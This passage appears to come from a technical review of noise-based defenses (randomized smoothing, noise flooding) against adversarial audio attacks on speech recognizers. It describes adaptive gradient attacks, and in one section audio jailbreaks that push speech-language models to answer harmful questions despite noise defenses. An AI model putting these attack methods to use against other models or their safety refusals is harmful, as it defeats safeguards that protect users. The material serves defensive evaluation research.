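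In defense of certification, Kumar and Goldstein point out that stronger attacks often break defenses that researchers have only tested, while a proof holds however much attacks improve. Shamsaie and Modarressi defend their small radius on these grounds. They call it a guaranteed floor and separately report how the system performed against stronger attacks. The position paper doesn't reject certification, and it ends with proposals for making the field more useful.

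The reply is convincing for yes-or-no decisions. A product designer can understand and use a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can unlock the door, and that guarantee holds whether or not the rest of the transcript is accurate. But size is still a problem, because even with the strict 99% rule, the ten-second example has a certificate only for perturbations at 51 dB or quieter. An attack at 40 dB, which people would still struggle to hear, is more than three times as large, and only testing can show whether the defense stops it.

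## How do the defenses hold up against an attacker who knows about them?

None of the tests of noise flooding described so far used an adaptive attack. Every adaptive attack on Pizarro and colleagues' random number formats succeeded. Randomized smoothing has been tested more thoroughly, beginning with Olivier and Raj's 2021 paper. The attacker in that paper had the recognizer's weights and knew about the noise and the filter.

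### Noisy gradients

A gradient-based attack changes the audio in the direction that most helps the attacker. If the defense adds random noise, this direction varies with each noise sample. An attacker who uses only one sample per step partly fits the perturbation to that particular noise, so the attack fails or uses a louder perturbation than necessary. This makes the defense look stronger than it is, an effect known as gradient masking or obfuscation.

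An attacker needs a perturbation δ that works on average over the noise. For an untargeted attack, this means increasing

L(δ) = E[ℓ(f(x + δ + ε), y)]

where f is the recognizer, x is the recording, ε is the defender's noise, y is the correct transcript and ℓ measures the recognizer's error. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so Expectation over Transformation (EoT) estimates it from n draws:

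∇L(δ) ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(f(x + δ + εᵢ), y)

Averaging the gradient over n random draws shrinks its random part in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the useful part of the gradient has length 1 and a single draw adds a random part of length 4 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the resulting gradient and the right direction is 0.24, where a perfect match would be 1. Averaging 16 draws raises it to 0.71, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.93.

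Olivier and Raj treat the enhancement filter as a step that gradients can't pass through, so their attack needs a different correction for it. They run the filter normally when transcribing the audio, but compute gradients as if the filter's output were equal to its input. This method, called a straight-through estimator, works well if the filter changes the audio only a little. Both corrections follow recommendations that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made in 2018.

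### Forcing a chosen sentence

Olivier and Raj attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings, using DeepSpeech 2 for all the targeted tests. For each recording, the attacker used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the transcript. The main result is the SNR at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds. In the table, "trained" means noise training plus the ROVER vote, and "untrained" means the filter plus the vote. The last column expresses the drop in SNR as an amplitude ratio.

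| System | WER, no attack | Target WER, attacked | SNR | Perturbation, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 0% | 27 dB | 1 |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 3% | 16 dB | 3.5 times |
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 8% | 14 dB | 4.5 times |
| Untrained, σ = 0.01 | 17% | 4% | 10 dB | 7.1 times |
| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 6% | 8 dB | 8.9 times |
| Untrained, σ = 0.02 | 31% | 6% | 5 dB | 12.6 times |

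The paper says that attacks on its best model need perturbations 10 times larger, which is about right at σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.01, where the trained system loses almost no accuracy on ordinary speech, the factor is 4.5, not far above the 3.5 that MP3 compression achieves without randomness.

The attacks on the defended systems also did not quite produce the exact target sentence, with a target WER of 4% to 8%. But none of the defenses recovered the speaker's words. The ground-truth WER was 100% in every row.

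At 14 dB the perturbation has a fifth of the speech's amplitude, and at 5 dB it has more than half. Both are well below the 20 to 25 dB at which Olivier and Raj expect people to start noticing the perturbation. They also say that at σ = 0.02 it stays audible even after the psychoacoustic attack has refined it. They support this with audio samples but no listening test.

Much of the protection comes from training the recognizer on noisy speech. When Olivier and Raj ran the noise-trained models without adding noise, the attack needed 19 dB for the model trained at σ = 0.01 and 15 dB for the model trained at σ = 0.02. Training alone therefore accounts for 8 of the 13 dB gained at the lower setting and 12 of the 19 dB gained at the higher one.

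### Making the transcript wrong

Untargeted attacks were much more successful. These are the word error rates under PGD, which Olivier and Raj capped at 100%:

| System | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 100% |
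| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| Untrained, σ = 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 92% |
| Untrained, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 83% |

The abstract's claim that the strongest defense is "robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise" is reasonable for targeted attacks, at least on average, but the results for untargeted attacks contradict it. At 35 dB, the perturbation is 56 times smaller than the speech and inaudible by the paper's estimate, yet the WER of the trained system at σ = 0.01 rises from 9% to 31%. At 25 dB, it reaches 59%.

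The defense still helps considerably. At 35 dB, the attack adds 22 percentage points to the trained system's WER, compared with 55 for the undefended model. The trained system does about as badly at 25 dB as the undefended model does at 35 dB, and the same 10 dB shift appears further along the table. An untargeted attacker therefore needs a perturbation about three times larger to do the same damage.

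Doubling σ gave the trained system no further protection against perturbations of 25 dB or quieter. At σ = 0.02, the noise alone makes the untrained system get more than a third of its words wrong, which is why the attack at 35 dB raises its error rate by only four points.

Voting over 16 copies did little against the attacks. Each cell below gives the result without the vote, then with it:

| Defense | No attack | PGD at 35 dB | PGD at 30 dB | PGD at 25 dB | Targeted attack, SNR |
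|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, σ = 0.01 | 11% → 9% | 30% → 31% | 46% → 43% | 57% → 59% | 14 → 14 dB |
| Training, σ = 0.02 | 19% → 14% | 35% → 34% | 46% → 46% | 64% → 60% | 8 → 8 dB |
| Filter, σ = 0.01 | 23% → 20% | 35% → 34% | 45% → 46% | 60% → 60% | 10 → 10 dB |
| Filter, σ = 0.02 | 41% → 36% | 44% → 40% | 55% → 46% | 62% → 56% | 5 → 5 dB |

The adaptive attack looks for a perturbation that works across many draws of noise, so it tends to cause the same errors in most copies, and a vote can't correct those. The vote helps most in the last row, where the defender's own noise causes many of the errors. A defender who can train on noisy speech could skip the vote and run one pass instead of 16, but would do two to five percentage points worse on ordinary speech and lose very little security.

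### Does the filter remove the attack or hide it?

Against targeted attacks, the filter looks better than noise training. The attacker needs 10 dB instead of 14 dB at σ = 0.01, and 5 dB instead of 8 dB at σ = 0.02. The filter may be removing part of the perturbation, mainly at frequencies where the speech is weak, so the attacker has to add more at other frequencies.

But the attack may also have used poor gradients. The filter multiplies each frequency by a gain between 0 and 1, while the straight-through estimator assumes a gain of 1 everywhere. Where the true gain is 0.1, a change to the audio reaches the recognizer at a tenth of its strength, but the attack computes the gradient as if the change arrived at full strength. It therefore wastes part of the perturbation on sound that the filter removes.

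The PGD results fit either explanation. At 25 dB and quieter, the filter is no better than noise training. At 20 dB its WER is 70%, compared with 81% for noise training, and at 15 dB it is 92%, compared with 100%.

An evaluator could settle the question by computing gradients through the filter. Its gain formula is ordinary arithmetic on the spectrum, so at least a close approximation should be possible. Another check is the genetic attack, which needs no gradients. Olivier and Raj (2022) recommend it in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* for models whose gradients an incomplete defense has obscured, but their 2021 tests didn't include it. When Żelasko and colleagues let an attacker compute gradients through their vocoder, its apparent protection almost disappeared. Until someone runs a similar test on the filter, its advantage of 3 to 4 dB over training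 remains doubtful.

### How hard did the attack try?

To show why adaptive attacks matter, Olivier and Raj also ran PGD without averaging the gradients. This produced word error rates of 29%, 39% and 54% at 35, 30 and 25 dB, compared with 34%, 46% and 60% when they averaged gradients over 16 draws. Their text gives σ = 0.01 for this comparison, but their table gives 0.02, which matches their other results.

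A gap of five to seven points suggests that noisy gradients explain only a small part of the measured robustness, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the ordinary attack probably gets fresh noise at each of its 50 steps, in which case much of the randomness averages out anyway. The comparison also doesn't show whether either version of the attack had stopped improving.

Each adaptive attack took 50 steps and computed 16 gradients per step, 800 in total. Olivier and Raj later ran PGD for 100 steps in one paper and 200 in another, against undefended recognizers. Roth and colleagues averaged over 100 noisy copies, but a better-designed attack still defeated their image detector. A convincing test would keep adding steps and draws until the WER stopped rising, and would restart the attack from several random points, but the 2021 paper reports doing neither.

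The attack also maximizes the average error of individual noisy transcripts, while the defense combines those transcripts by voting. An attack aimed at the vote would favour errors that recur across the noisy copies. It may not do much more damage, though, because the vote already helps so little.

A stronger attack can only raise these error rates, so the 31% at 35 dB is best read as a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker can do at that level, give or take a few points because the number of recordings is small.

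### Newer recognizers

In *Recent improvements*, Olivier and Raj attacked seven newer recognizers but did not test smoothing on any of them. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached its target every time on the two Transformer models, at 37 and 40 dB, and on three versions of wav2vec 2.0, at 32 to 35 dB. On DeepSpeech 2, the attack had needed louder noise, at 27 dB. If smoothing with σ = 0.01 forced the noise to be 13 dB louder on the Transformers, as the trained defense did on DeepSpeech 2, the attack would succeed at 24 to 27 dB, where people might not notice it.

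The same attack succeeded on only 66% of recordings against an undefended recurrent encoder-decoder model, at an average SNR of 14 dB. DeepSpeech 2 needed noise, training and a vote to reach that SNR. Yet the recurrent models were easier to attack with PGD than the Transformers were. Olivier and Raj can't explain the contradiction, but they suspect that the extra depth of encoder-decoder models obscures their gradients. A low SNR under a single attack can therefore result from difficulty optimizing the attack, which is another reason for caution about the filter.

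In a brief test by Olivier and Raj on Whisper's base model, smoothing with σ = 0.02 reduced the word error rate under PGD at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%, and smoothing with σ = 0.03 reduced it to 27.8%. The lower rate is still more than twice the defended model's 9.6% on ordinary speech. Olivier and Raj don't describe this attack as adaptive, so an attacker who knows about the defense might do more damage. The smoothed base model still did better under attack than Whisper's undefended large model, which has about 20 times as many parameters and had error rates of 34.1% at 40 dB and 45.3% at 35 dB.

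The same paper attacks Whisper's language detector. A 30-step attack at 45 dB made the medium-sized model choose the wrong language, which pushed the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. Language detection produces a single label, so the defender could smooth and certify it like any other classifier, though Olivier and Raj did not try this. For a ten-second recording and 10,000 copies, a certificate at 45 dB would need noise about 3 dB below the speech.

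Keeping a model's weights secret does little to protect it if it is a fine-tuned version of a public model. In *TransferBreaker*, perturbations computed on public models at 27 dB or quieter raised the average WER of their fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. *TransferBreaker* reports that preprocessing defenses often fail against such attacks, but that training the private model on attacked recordings reduces the WER to 27.8%.

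It also considers an informed attacker who applies the same training method to their own data and attacks the resulting copy. This would be easier against a smoothing defense, because the only secret is the particular draw of noise.

### Models that answer spoken questions

Speech-language models take a spoken question and generate an answer, and attackers try to make them answer harmful questions they would normally refuse. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) added white noise once to each recording, which they call noise flooding, although it involves no flooding score. Without the defense, attacks with perturbations at around 60 dB succeeded on 90% to 94% of questions across four models. Noise at 60 dB, about as quiet as the attack, reduced the success rate to between 3% and 8%, and noise at 24 dB reduced it to 2.5% or less.

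When the attacker knew about the defense, the attack's success rate on one model with noise at 24 dB rose to 68.2%, compared with 90.9% with no defense. The average SNR of the attack fell from 60 dB to 10 dB, which means the perturbation was about 300 times larger and easily heard.

Both numbers are uncertain. The attack had no limit or penalty on loudness and took steps ten times larger than before, so quieter perturbations may also work. It ran for at most 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack could succeed more often. But it stopped at the first harmful answer, so some successes may have depended on the particular noise drawn. With noise at 30 dB, the defense also reduced the share of harmless questions that the two best models answered helpfully, from 81% and 79% to 69% and 71%.

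In other tests, some attacks survived noise that the attacker had not planned for. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports that noise at 20 dB did nothing to protect the model Phi-4-Multimodal. The attack succeeded on 17 of 23 harmful requests with the noise and 16 without it. Louder noise, at 10 dB, had more effect on two Qwen models. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested white noise on Qwen2-Audio against two kinds of attacker, and one still succeeded more than 20% of the time and the other more than 90%. The attacks in *SpeechGuard* were extremely quiet, which probably explains why a little noise was enough to stop them.

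*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that Gaussian noise also protected speech denoisers, but only when it was loud enough to harm their performance. The attacker in that test didn't adapt to the defense. The result matters for denoised smoothing because the denoiser gives an attacker another target. *SmoothGuard* (2025) extends voting to models that give free-form answers by grouping similar answers to noisy inputs. The paper tests this on images and leaves audio for later work.

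Shamsaie and Modarressi ran a more demanding adaptive test on their voice assistant. The attacker had 1,000 steps, five restarts and a perturbation allowed to reach the masking threshold. The table shows how often it forced a chosen response, along with the WER measured on ordinary speech:

| Defense | Forced response | WER, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Neural denoiser | 53.7% | 7.9% |
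| Training with Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing of the input | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| Training on PGD attacks | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Shaped noise in training | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Input smoothing helped more than Gaussian noise in training alone but less than training on attacks, and it had the highest WER. Shamsaie and Modarressi's own method, in the last row, adds shaped noise to the waveform and the latents only during training, and penalizes changes in the model's response.

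The attack treats the assistant's quantizer as the identity function when it computes gradients. This approximation was good enough to break the undefended assistant, but it may be worse for a model trained to resist changes in the latents. A gradient-free attack would also be a useful check here.

### Reshaping the speech

Unlike the attacks above, which add a signal to the recording, the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* regenerates the speech. A neural network called WavLM converts the recording into features that describe its sounds, the attacker changes these features by at most 10% of their size, and a vocoder turns them back into audio. The attack penalizes jitter and extra high-frequency energy so that the result sounds natural.

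The attacker computed everything on the undefended small version of Whisper. The table gives the WER on English recordings, with a PGD attack for comparison:

| Defense | No attack | PGD | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.8% | 15.5% | 57.0% |
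| AudioPure (diffusion model) | 6.2% | 8.4% | 70.9% |
| "PVP Vote" | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.6% |

Most of the defenses that stopped PGD had little effect on the new attack, even though the attacker knew nothing about them. Ten listeners judged 86% of the attacked clips indistinguishable from the originals, and their transcripts had a WER of 5.5%. The attack also worked when clips were played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a smartphone microphone, with a WER of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for ordinary recordings.

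The paper doesn't define "PVP Vote". The name suggests a vote over numerical precisions. The almost unchanged WER on ordinary speech also fits that better than it fits Gaussian noise, although the paper cites Olivier and Raj's smoothing among its preprocessing defenses. No other column covers Gaussian noise or smoothing. The closest is AudioPure, the diffusion defense of Wu and colleagues, which adds a little noise and then removes it, and which lowered the attack's WER by less than five points.

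Smoothing might do better with louder noise, but here the attacker's changes are part of the speech, so noise loud enough to cover them could also cover the words.

The certificate is unlikely to help either. It holds only if the difference between the two waveforms stays within a limit, and a vocoder doesn't reproduce a waveform sample by sample. The difference between two clips that sound the same can be as large as the speech itself, an SNR of about 0 dB.

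### Between the proof and the attack

For attacks that do add a signal, the smallest perturbation that works is no larger than that of any successful attack and no smaller than the certified radius. In the earlier ten-second example with σ = 0.01, the largest certificate from 10,000 copies covers perturbations up to 3.2σ, or 56 dB. In the same example, a perturbation at 35 dB, the level that raised the trained system's WER to 31%, has a length of about 36σ. One at 14 dB, where the targeted attack succeeded, has a length of about 400σ.

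For a targeted attack, the smallest perturbation that works could lie anywhere in a 42 dB range, assuming the certificate is for a yes-or-no question on which all the noisy copies agree. For untargeted attacks the range is about 21 dB, but this comparison is less exact because a WER of 31% is an average over recordings, while a certificate applies to only one recording.

Stronger attacks are more likely to narrow both ranges than stronger certificates are. Using ten times as many noisy copies would extend the certificate by less than 2 dB, whereas someone attacking a single recording could run ten times as many gradient steps with only a modest amount of computation.
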